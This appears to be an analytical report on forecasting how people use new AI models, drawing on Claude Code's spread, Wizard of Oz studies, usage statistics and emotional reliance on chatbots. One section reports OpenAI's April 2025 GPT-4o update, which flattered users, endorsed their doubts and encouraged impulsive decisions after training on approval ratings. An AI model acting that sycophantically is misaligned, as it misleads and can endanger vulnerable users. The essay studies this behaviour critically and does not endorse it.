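In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Boris Cherny says he built the first version in a couple of days, soon after joining Anthropic in September 2024, mainly to learn how the company's programming interface worked. It first surprised him when he asked what music he was listening to, which was not really a programming task, and the model wrote a little code to find out. According to *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, he gave the prototype to his team about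 two days after building it, and the next day he found the engineer who sat opposite him using it to code. Its use spread from his immediate colleagues to theirs, and about a fifth of Anthropic's engineers used the first internal release on its first day.

Anthropic's staff then used the program for four or five months before the public could. In *Head of Claude Code*, a February 2026 interview, Cherny says the company did this because it wasn't sure the program was safe. He compares formal tests to keeping the model in a petri dish, and thinks a developer also has to see how it behaves in real use.

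Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025. Cherny says he was surprised that May, when he saw a data scientist in the office analysing a database in a terminal. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* (2026), a summary of the same interview, adds that the rest of the data science team was doing the same within a week. Querying a database is still fairly close to programming, but other staff used the program for work that was less like it. By mid-2025, according to *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, finance employees with no coding experience were writing out the steps of a task in plain English and having the program carry them out. The same document has chapters on marketing, design and legal work.

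Cherny recalls that for about six months, many customers also used Claude Code for tasks other than coding. One was growing tomatoes with its help, another was analysing their own genome, and another recovered wedding photographs from a corrupted disk. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he had been saying for some time that Claude Code was a general agent disguised as a tool for developers.

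He was writing on 12 January 2026, the day Anthropic launched Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program. A small team had built it in about ten days. Anthropic says in its launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), that it had expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, and that they did, then quickly began using it for almost everything else.

Cherny therefore saw an employee using the product for more than its intended purpose about eight months before Anthropic made a version for everyone else. This is good evidence that watching a few real users can give early warning, though it is less clear that the warning can come before release. Anthropic's staff had already used Claude Code for months when it went public, and Cherny remembers seeing this use three months after that. Perhaps staff had been doing other work with it all along and he hadn't noticed. The earlier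 model may also not have been good enough, and a trial can only show what people do with the version they have. Cherny says that growth picked up sharply with Opus 4, a stronger model released in May 2025, the same month he saw Brendan's terminal.

These accounts also come from people looking back on a success, who can easily remember the data scientist and forget the odd uses that led nowhere. Anthropic would need a dated list of every unusual use by its staff in early 2025 to show how well those uses predicted what customers did later.

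Anthropic released Cowork in stages, first to Mac users on an expensive subscription plan, then to subscribers on a cheaper plan four days later, and to businesses a week after that. At launch, it warned that the program could delete files if told to. By 24 January, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, Anthropic had added protection against deletion after a user accidentally removed some files. The accident apparently helped Anthropic decide what to do about a hazard it had already foreseen.

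A developer that relies on expert users may still pick the wrong ones. Cherny told Platformer that the people who get the most value from Claude Code are not the ones he would expect. The winners of an Anthropic contest for people building things with a newer model included an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter. Von Hippel would probably not be surprised, because those people had needs that the engineers lacked. Their success suggests that an open invitation or pyramiding would work better than letting the developer choose whom to invite.

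### Imitating the capability

All of this requires a model that people can use. When designers want to know how people would behave with a machine that nobody can build yet, they can simulate the machine's capability and test it with real users, which is the reverse of using a user simulator.

In the early 1980s, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz at IBM wanted to know whether people could write letters by talking to a machine that typed what they said (*Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, 1983). Speech recognition could not yet do this well, so they hid a skilled typist in another room. The typist typed what participants said, and the words appeared on the participants' screen.

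The researchers varied the imaginary machine's vocabulary, which was 1,000 words, 5,000 words or unlimited. If someone used a word outside the vocabulary, the screen showed a row of Xs, and the speaker had to spell the word or choose another. Some participants had to pause after every word, while others could speak continuously. Gould and colleagues found that some versions could be at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even for first-time users. They concluded that a machine with a large vocabulary might be useful even if people had to pause between words. This mattered because recognising separate words is a much easier engineering problem than recognising continuous speech.

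The typist's speed also limited the experiment, because people talk faster than anyone can type on an ordinary keyboard. The simulated machine was therefore slower than a real one might be. *Listening typewriter simulation studies*, a later partial replication, used a shorthand machine instead.

Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, after the man behind the curtain, and they still use it. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 14 people explored a data dashboard while sharing their screens with what they believed was an AI assistant. A researcher watched, listened to them think aloud, and decided when to interrupt with a suggestion, sometimes using GPT-4o to draft it. In *PAPEL* (2026), a graduate student played an assistant that helps parents teach small children English through games. Some parents began to copy the assistant's phrasing. One said it was exhausting to keep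 the game going while working out how to teach, so they copied the assistant without thinking.

The researchers saw the parents change their own behaviour in response to a system that didn't exist yet, which conversation replay could not have shown.

A hidden person can imitate a capability that some person has and can use about as fast as the machine would. This includes many of the capabilities a chatbot developer might add next. A researcher with good notes could play a model that remembers what a user said weeks ago, and one with a remote connection could play a model that works on someone's computer all afternoon. Speed matters less for long jobs. If a future model will need several hours to write a report, a team could write it overnight and the user might not know the difference. A developer could also approximate a stronger model by having the current one attempt a problem a hundred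 times and an expert pick the best answer.

A person posing as a model cannot read a million lines of code in a minute or solve problems that no person can solve. Low cost and constant availability are just as hard to imitate. Much of what people do with chatbots depends on the model being available at any hour for almost nothing, while a hidden typist serves one person at a time during working hours. Some uses also depend on the user believing that nobody is listening. Having a researcher play the model while people confided in it would require a deception that most ethics boards would reject.

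In the rate formula, a hidden human helps estimate *w*, the share of use that each situation will have, but not *m*, because the wizard doesn't misbehave the way a language model does. To estimate *m*, the developer would have to collect the requests and give them to the real model later. In most of these studies, researchers also chose the task in advance. Gould's participants composed letters because he asked them to, so his study couldn't have revealed that people would set timers by talking to their phones.

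### The update that trial users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI gave an updated version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, to a small number of users, who liked it. OpenAI then released it to everyone, but withdrew it within days because it flattered people to an absurd and possibly dangerous degree. This case is a problem for the view that a trial with real users is enough.

OpenAI's fullest account of the update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means trying to please the user. The updated model praised people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began going back to an earlier version, which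 took about a day.

The trial was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the developer compares the two groups. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. According to a New York Times investigation, which Khaleej Times reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, people preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return daily.

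None of these measures could distinguish an answer that helped a user from one that only pleased them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal for this update, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. It then tested the model partly by counting the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, so the trial provided much less independent evidence than it appeared to.

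OpenAI has expert testers who spend time talking to each new model, which the company informally calls a vibe check, and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But the Times's sources say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results from users and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

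A longer trial might have helped. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People may enjoy a chatbot's compliments at first but tire of them within a month. By then, some might also have acted on bad advice that the model had praised, or begun to depend on the model.

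But a longer trial could also have made the update look better, because daily return visits had already counted in its favour, and people becoming dependent on a chatbot return every day. OpenAI would have needed different measures, such as asking participants after a month what they had done on the model's advice, or having other people read a sample of the conversations.

The readers would probably have mattered more than the month-long duration, because the public noticed the problem in only about three days, probably in part because people began showing each other their conversations. Praise that seems fair to the person receiving it can look ridiculous to others, but in a small trial almost nobody else sees it.

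An A/B test also compares the new version only with the old one, so it can miss faults that both share. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* notes that the version OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too. Some warning signs came before the update. The Star's 2025 reprint of the Times investigation describes one of the first, a series of puzzling emails sent to OpenAI's leaders in March by people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. That warning came from ordinary full-scale use, through emails rather than statistics.

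The case is therefore stronger evidence against trusting a trial's scores than against testing with real people. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and replaying old conversations and grading the new replies for flattery might well have caught it. The company has since said that it will let testers' doubts block a launch, and that it may add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give detailed feedback. These users can explain problems that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can't, but people who sign up to test a chatbot are likely to be fonder of chatbots than most users are.

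### What small groups miss

A company's own staff are the easiest group to start with, but they are among the least typical users. Cherny says in *Head of Claude Code* that Anthropic screens its employees for technical ability and that even its designers mostly code. Staff can also use the models very heavily without paying, so they have little reason to limit their use as a customer would. Previews for invited outsiders also miss some kinds of users. OpenAI's 2022 review reports that people used GPT-3 to advertise dubious medicine, and companies don't invite people like that to previews. Cowork's first outside users, who paid $100 or $200 a month, probably gave a good indication of how people would use it for office work but little indication of what a bored teenager would try.

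Free time may also affect how much people use a model. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports that Claude Code took off over the winter, when developers and hobbyists had time to experiment. A two-week trial among busy people in October might have shown much less use.

Small groups also miss rare uses. If a fraction *p* of people would try something, the chance that at least one person in a random group of *n* tries it is

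*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The developer needs a group of about 3/*p* users to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The last column below assumes 500 million users, the weekly number OpenAI gave for ChatGPT in April 2025.

| People who would try the use | Chance of seeing it among 1,000 people | Group needed for a 95% chance | People doing it after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 300 | 5 million |
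| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 | 5,000 |

Lead users can greatly reduce these numbers. If the developer can find people who are 50 times as likely as others to try the use in the third row, it needs 600 of them instead of 30,000. But it learns only that the use exists. To estimate how common the use will be among the public, the developer would also have to know how much more likely lead users are to try it, and it can't learn that from lead users alone.

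The table is also based on the assumption that people come up with a use independently, when many copy it from someone else. Anthropic (2026) describes Austin Lau, a marketer at the company who had never written code and at first did not know what Claude Code was for. A colleague posted a guide for non-technical staff, and a week after following it, Lau had built one tool that produces variations of an advertisement and another that drafts copy for search ads. He has since demonstrated them to colleagues and customers.

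Suppose that everyone who takes up a new use shows it to 20 people, and a tenth of them copy it. Each user then brings in two more, and the number of new users doubles with every round. If the developer has given the model to only a random 5% of the public, just one in 20 of the people who see the use demonstrated can try it, so each user brings in 0.1 more on average. Ten inventors would recruit about one other person, and the developer would see a use that didn't catch on, even though it could spread to millions after full release.

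A developer can partly avoid this by giving access to whole groups whose members know each other, such as a hospital, a school or a small town, instead of to scattered individuals. Anthropic's staff were such a group, which may be why non-programmers there took up Claude Code so readily after a few colleagues showed them how. Uses that spread among strangers through videos and posts would still be hard to catch, because most viewers wouldn't have access to the model.

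## How much users change when a model improves

How well old conversations predict new ones depends largely on how much people change their requests when the model improves. OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 couldn't isolate this effect. The cleanest measurement comes from an experiment in which researchers gave comparable people different image generators.

### Prompts written for two image generators

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people wrote prompts for an OpenAI image generator to try to reproduce a target image. The researchers randomly gave each person either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without saying which. Each participant saw one of 15 targets, which were marketing images, graphic designs and photographs of buildings, and had 25 minutes to write at least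 ten prompts. Everyone earned $4, and the 20% of participants whose best image came closest to the target earned another $8.

To score a prompt, the researchers had the model draw ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, a gap that widened over the ten attempts, and they more often refined an earlier prompt instead of starting again. Nouns and adjectives made up about half of the prompts in both groups, so the extra words were not padding.

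The researchers then replayed the prompts, running each group's on both models. This let them split the gain in two:

model effect = *Q*(DALL-E 3, old prompts) − *Q*(DALL-E 2, old prompts)

prompting effect = *Q*(DALL-E 3, new prompts) − *Q*(DALL-E 3, old prompts)

*Q* is the average similarity. People using DALL-E 2 wrote the "old prompts", and people using DALL-E 3 wrote the "new prompts". The table gives the gain over DALL-E 2 with old prompts.

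| Prompts written by users of | Images by DALL-E 2 | Images by DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

A developer who replayed old requests would learn the model effect, 0.0084, which is only about half of the gain people got. The other half, 0.0079 after rounding, came from how people had adapted their prompts.

Prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no significant gain on DALL-E 2, which apparently couldn't use the extra detail. The even split therefore depends on the order of the calculation. If the new prompts stay fixed and only the model changes, the model accounts for 0.0144, or nearly 90% of the total gain. A forecaster needs the calculation that changes the model while keeping the old prompts, because only those prompts exist before a release.

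The prompting effect is also much less certain than the model effect, because estimating it means comparing prompts by different people rather than the same prompts on two models. Its *p*-value of 0.024 implies that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.015, so adaptation might account for a small part of the gain or most of it.

In a third group, GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 drew it, which was the standard setting for outside developers. The rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of using DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning, and it had access only to the prompt, not the target. This result suggests that if a developer had a language model rewrite old conversations for a more capable system, the rewriter would need to know what the user was trying to do.

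People may not always respond to a better model by working harder. Jahani and colleagues describe the quality of a result as 1 − exp(−*θsx*), where *θ* is the model's ability, *s* is the user's skill and *x* is the user's effort, which costs *k* per unit. The best amount of effort for the user is then

*x** = ln(*θs*/*k*) / (*θs*)

They say that this amount rises as the model improves. But by their formula it stops rising when *θs* reaches about 2.7 times *k*, where quality is about 63% of perfect. Beyond that point it falls, because a better model lets people get a good result with less effort. The participants had to make ten attempts and could triple their pay, so they had unusual reasons to keep trying. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card might write a shorter prompt for the better model.

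The experiment covers one change of model, on one task, in sessions of less than half an hour. Every participant had to copy a picture, so they could change how they did it, but they couldn't choose a new use for the better model, such as illustrating a children's book with DALL-E 3.

### New habits or new people

Records of real use cover far more tasks, but the users they cover change from month to month. In the hypothetical example below, a chatbot's early users send 30% of their messages about code. Then an equal number of newcomers join and send as many messages, 5% of them about code.

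| | Early users | Newcomers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomers join | 30% | | 30% |
| After, if nobody changes habits | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| After, if early users code more | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |

Coding's share of overall use falls even if the early users respond to a better model by coding more. A researcher who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that these users had responded by coding less.

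A change in *w* has the same effect in the rate formula whether old or new users caused it, but the difference matters for forecasting. Newcomers often begin arriving before the next release, so the developer can replay their conversations. Replay can't capture habits that people form in response to the new model.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80%. OpenAI has continued to publish such figures, and *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice has since overtaken writing, with 28.1% of requests, and that coding help has fallen to 4.6%. The 13-point fall in writing is a large change in *w*, although people were already using ChatGPT for all of these things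 in 2024.

Changes in users' ages can explain little of the fall in writing's share of messages. The share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose five percentage points in a year, according to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (August 2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's data. If writing's share were 20 points lower among older people than among younger people, that shift would lower its overall share by only one point. But ChatGPT's users have also changed in other ways, such as where they live, and the effects could add up.

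Some requests may have moved elsewhere. These OpenAI figures cover individual ChatGPT accounts but not business accounts. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also grew quickly in the same period, with weekly users increasing more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026 (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, 2026). Coding could therefore shrink as a share of ChatGPT use even while people use AI for more of their coding.

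Following people from the day they join avoids mixing old users with new ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) does this for accounts opened since October 2025. Six months after joining, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The increase in messages is fairly good evidence that people's habits change. The task count includes every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can only go up. Someone who usually asks for recipes would seem to have broadened her use after a single question about tax. New models and features also came out during those six months, so neither figure isolates the effect of a better model.

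The time of year can also affect how people use a model. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) compared a week in February 2026 with a sample from the previous November. On Claude's consumer website, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about the time of the February sample, but it attributes these changes partly to winter holidays and a wave of casual new users.

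The ten most common tasks also fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, partly because coding was moving to Claude Code, which Anthropic counts separately. The previous edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that the top ten tasks' share had risen slightly, so the fall may not be a lasting trend.

The day of the week can matter even more. Anthropic (2026) reports in the June edition that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, about twice the change between November and February. A developer that released a model on a Friday and looked at the traffic on Saturday could easily mistake the weekend rise for users adapting to the new model.

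A panel of people who share their conversations over a long period would let researchers compare the same users before and after several releases. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for example, has collected a year of ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 volunteers in the United States. Researchers would still have to allow for seasonal changes, since questions about schoolwork fall by half over the winter break.

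### What experienced users do differently

Another approach is to compare experienced users with beginners. In the March index, Anthropic found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was about three points within the same narrow kinds of task, and about four after also adjusting for factors such as model and country. The experienced users also used Claude more for work.

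Learning from practice would explain this, but early joiners may have been more skilled from the start. People who got poor results may also have left, and Anthropic could not observe them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how closely people supervise Claude Code. By default, the program asks for permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work Claude does after one instruction), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step, while experienced users let the program run and step in when something seems wrong.

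This sort of change could affect a safety forecast even if the task stayed the same. A simulated user who checks every command might stop a mistake that an experienced user would notice only after the program deleted a file.

But the people with 750 sessions were unusually heavy users and don't represent typical beginners a few months later. All the accounts in this comparison had opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have liked automatic approval from the start, or may simply have got round to changing the setting. They may also have interrupted more because their tasks were harder.

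In the same study, the longest turns, roughly the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released a model. Anthropic concludes that model ability wasn't the only cause and that people had been giving existing models less freedom than the models could handle.

That is plausible, but a smooth rise doesn't rule out an effect of new models. If people take weeks to learn what each model can do, the effects of several releases will overlap and be hard to tell apart. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

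How people use Claude Code has also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%, and running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%. Some of this may be a direct effect of better models, which perhaps leave fewer bugs to fix, but managers, salespeople and lawyers were also among the fastest-growing groups of users. The sample includes about 235,000 people, with fewer than two sessions each on average, so it is poorly suited to showing whether the same programmers changed what they did.

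*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that they produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so new hires can't be the whole explanation. It is still hard to say how much of the increase the tools caused, because an employee might adopt one just as she starts a project that would have raised her output anyway.

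### The model, the product and the price

Even when the same people change how they use Claude, the cause may be something other than a better model, such as a different product. The June index rates, from 1 to 5, how much people leave for Claude to decide. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than ordinary Claude conversations, and about two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, people writing a blog post typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in an ordinary conversation, but gave Claude Code a single instruction.

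The gap was still 0.26 points among sessions with Sonnet, a less powerful model, so it isn't explained by Claude Code users choosing Anthropic's most capable models more often. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But people choose which product to use, so some of the gap may come from differences in who uses Claude Code.

Product settings can also change the figures even when users' habits stay the same. Anthropic later made auto mode, which doesn't rely on manual approval, the default for most Claude Code plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* notes that users had been approving 97% of permission requests. The switch would have made automatic running more common even if nobody trusted the model more than before.

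How much people use Codex can depend heavily on their workplace. In June 2026, Codex generated 99.8% of the AI output that OpenAI's own staff got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3% for business customers and 16.5% for individual users. Johnston and colleagues point out that these figures should be similar if use depends only on what the model can do. Encouragement also mattered at OpenAI. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share rose from about 20% to 75% within a month that spring, while the company was running training sessions to promote it.

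Price and convenience changed as well. OpenAI reports that the number of individual Codex users who were not developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. Over the same period, it released Mac and Windows apps, opened Codex to free and low-cost accounts, and updated it for office work. Any of these changes could have brought in new users without a better model, but a better model could also have done so, since a lawyer has little reason to open a coding tool until it can do legal work. New users are therefore sometimes part of a model's effect, which makes it hard to subtract them when measuring that effect.

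Some Codex users do seem to have become more ambitious. Johnston and colleagues had a language model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The table gives the share of individual users who made at least one request of a given estimated length during the month.

| Longest request would take a person | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
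| At least 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

The requests themselves probably got longer, either because users learned to hand over more work or because new users brought bigger tasks. Heavier use could also raise both figures, since people who send more requests are more likely to include a long one, but it can't easily explain both increases. If everyone drew requests at random from an unchanged mix, the first row would require about 2.8 times as many requests per person, and the second about 14 times as many.

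It is similarly hard to tell how much a new feature changes what people do. IT之家 reports that requests involving images and other media reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI released a better image model in April 2026. The new ability may explain some of the increase, but the share had been rising since the start of the year, and a launch also brings publicity that makes people curious.

A developer could separate these causes by repeating the image experiment with a chatbot. The developer would keep the app, price and announcements the same, give a random group of users the new model several months early, and replay each group's requests on both models. Users would have to be free to choose their own tasks.

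### Uses without a category

Most of these studies would have trouble detecting a new use, because the researchers sort requests into categories they chose beforehand. OpenAI's study of new accounts used 53 categories, and *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), also from OpenAI, sorts work requests into 165 activities. A request that roughly fits an existing category counts as growth in an old use. One that fits no category may be left out of the results, as in the Codex study, where Johnston and colleagues excluded requests labelled "other" from their task shares.

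The March index cannot record entirely new kinds of work that AI makes possible, because Anthropic takes its list of tasks from O*NET, an American database of what people do in their jobs. A task can be new to the index only if people already did it at work and researchers had not yet seen anyone doing it with Claude. The index therefore does not establish that new uses are rare, even though almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one and far fewer were new than in the previous edition.

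Anthropic also has software that groups similar requests without a fixed list of categories, which is better for finding unexpected uses. However, the autonomy study leaves out groups with too few customers, and a new use will usually have very few.

Wilmers and colleagues found a more promising example at Anthropic, where AI agents produced so much text that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read what their own agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents. Few people could have needed such tools when chatbots wrote only short answers, but a classifier with fixed categories might well label building them as ordinary software development.

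Researchers can add categories once they notice a gap. By June 2026, Anthropic had decided that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used its models, and it had begun sorting conversations into more than 30 types by what they produced. To find new uses sooner, a developer could group the requests labelled "other" after each release and search older conversations for similar ones. A growing group with almost no earlier examples would probably be a new use.

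Researchers have the best measurements of how the proportions of familiar uses change. Large samples show that these can shift by several percentage points within months, but usually not why. Researchers have weaker measurements of new ways to pursue an old goal. The image experiment isolates the effect of a better model, but only for copying pictures. The studies of coding agents show people delegating longer jobs, but don't cleanly separate the model's effect from other causes. Researchers have hardly measured new uses. None of these studies estimates how much of today's use is of a kind that was absent a year earlier, so their mostly familiar categories are weak evidence that people have stopped inventing new uses.

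## Whether therapy, jailbreak personas and automated agents could have been foreseen

Because usage statistics reveal so little about new uses, the best evidence on whether anyone can foresee them comes from individual cases. Three have drawn a lot of attention: people confiding in chatbots, people inventing characters to get a chatbot to ignore its rules, and people leaving a model to work by itself in a loop. The same five questions apply to each:

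1. Did anyone predict this kind of use?
2. Did anyone predict its scale?
3. Did earlier records contain traces of it?
4. How long after the capability arrived did the use spread?
5. Would replay, a user simulator or a small trial have shown it?

### Computer therapy since 1966

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published an account of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room.

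That same year, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues proposed using such a program for treatment. They imagined a shared computer that could handle several hundred patients an hour in hospitals short of therapists. Weizenbaum was horrified and opposed the idea in a 1976 book. People had therefore proposed computer therapy, tried a crude version and argued about it more than 45 years before ChatGPT, although Colby was thinking of hospital patients rather than people using it at home.

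AI companions were also on the market by then. Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend, opened to the public in 2017. When its maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users described something like grief, and Reuters reported the next month that about 250,000 people were paying for the app. OpenAI could have learned this from the news, though not from its own logs.

A small share of early public posts about chatbots shows the same use. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) sorted about 6,550 chatbot prompts shared on Twitter, and classed 37 of them (0.6%) as life counselling and 129 (2%) as role-play. *Interrogating AI* (2024) studied 201 Reddit posts about playing with ChatGPT and found four in which someone asked the chatbot for its personal opinion or advice. These counts are probably too low, because people rarely post their private troubles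 publicly, but a developer could still have learned from them that the use existed.

### The warning from GPT-4o's testers

OpenAI also had a warning from its own tests. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024) describes trials with internal users and testing by more than 100 outsiders between March and June. Some people spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI warned that users might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for human company, and that a model that remembered details about them could encourage dependence. It thought the humanlike voice might increase the risk, and said it needed to study more varied users over longer periods.

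Nine months later, after withdrawing the flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago". It admitted that this use "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of its pre-release checks. OpenAI had therefore predicted this kind of use but seems not to have expected it to grow so quickly.

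OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models in October 2025, 14 months after the warning. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on the new test and the October version 0.976, where 1 is a perfect score. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for this test, so the first score doesn't mean that half of GPT-5's ordinary replies encouraged dependence. But it does show that a fault the earlier tests had missed was easy to find once OpenAI tested for it, even without knowing how many people would confide in the model.

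OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so 0.15% would be roughly a million people. These estimates are uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the signs are so rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would make up two-thirds of a 0.15% figure.

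At that rate, a developer would need about 2,000 randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person in a given week. With 100 users, the chance would be 14%. GPT-4o's testers still noticed something, perhaps because they were looking at milder signs than those OpenAI later counted.

### Why surveys and chat logs give such different shares

Emotional support looks like a common use of chatbots in surveys but a rare one in logs. In February 2026, 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, including one in five of those under 30, and 4% said they used them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). In a poll by KFF (2026), a health research organisation, 16% of adults had asked an AI tool about mental health in the past year. A study in JAMA Pediatrics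 found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from chatbots, according to KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026).

Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. David Deming, an economist who worked on the study, cited this figure in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, on the blog forklightning, to dispute a Harvard Business Review article that had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. The article relied on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people are more likely to write about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than one that converted cups to grams.

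Most of the gap between surveys and logs arises because surveys count people, while logs usually count messages. Suppose half of all adults use a chatbot, and a fifth of those users ask it for emotional support in one message out of 20. If all users send the same number of messages, 10% of adults use it for emotional support, but those requests make up only 1% of messages. OpenAI's estimates of attachment show the same effect within one set of data, with signs of it in 0.15% of weekly users but only 0.03% of messages.

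Usage categories can also hide emotional support. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) counts a message as "expressing" only if the user shares views or feelings without seeking information or action, but people in distress usually want one or the other. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts about mental health, describes people asking ChatGPT to draft messages for difficult conversations, help them plan what to tell a therapist, and turn their daily notes into a journal. A classifier could reasonably label all three requests as writing.

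Differing definitions also explain why Anthropic's figures seem to have doubled in a year. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning motivated by an emotional or psychological need, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a figure of about 6%, but it counted anyone asking what to do in their personal life, including whether to take a job or how to pay off a debt. Relationships accounted for 12% of these conversations, or about 0.7% of all use.

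The surveys and logs also cover different populations. The 1.9% figure covers adults with individual ChatGPT accounts and leaves out the teenagers in the JAMA Pediatrics study and everyone who confides in another company's chatbot. The surveys are probably the better guide for deciding whether to test a model for emotional reliance, because they come closer to showing how many people might be harmed. The logs are better for forecasting how often a model will receive such messages.

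### Twenty months of gradual change

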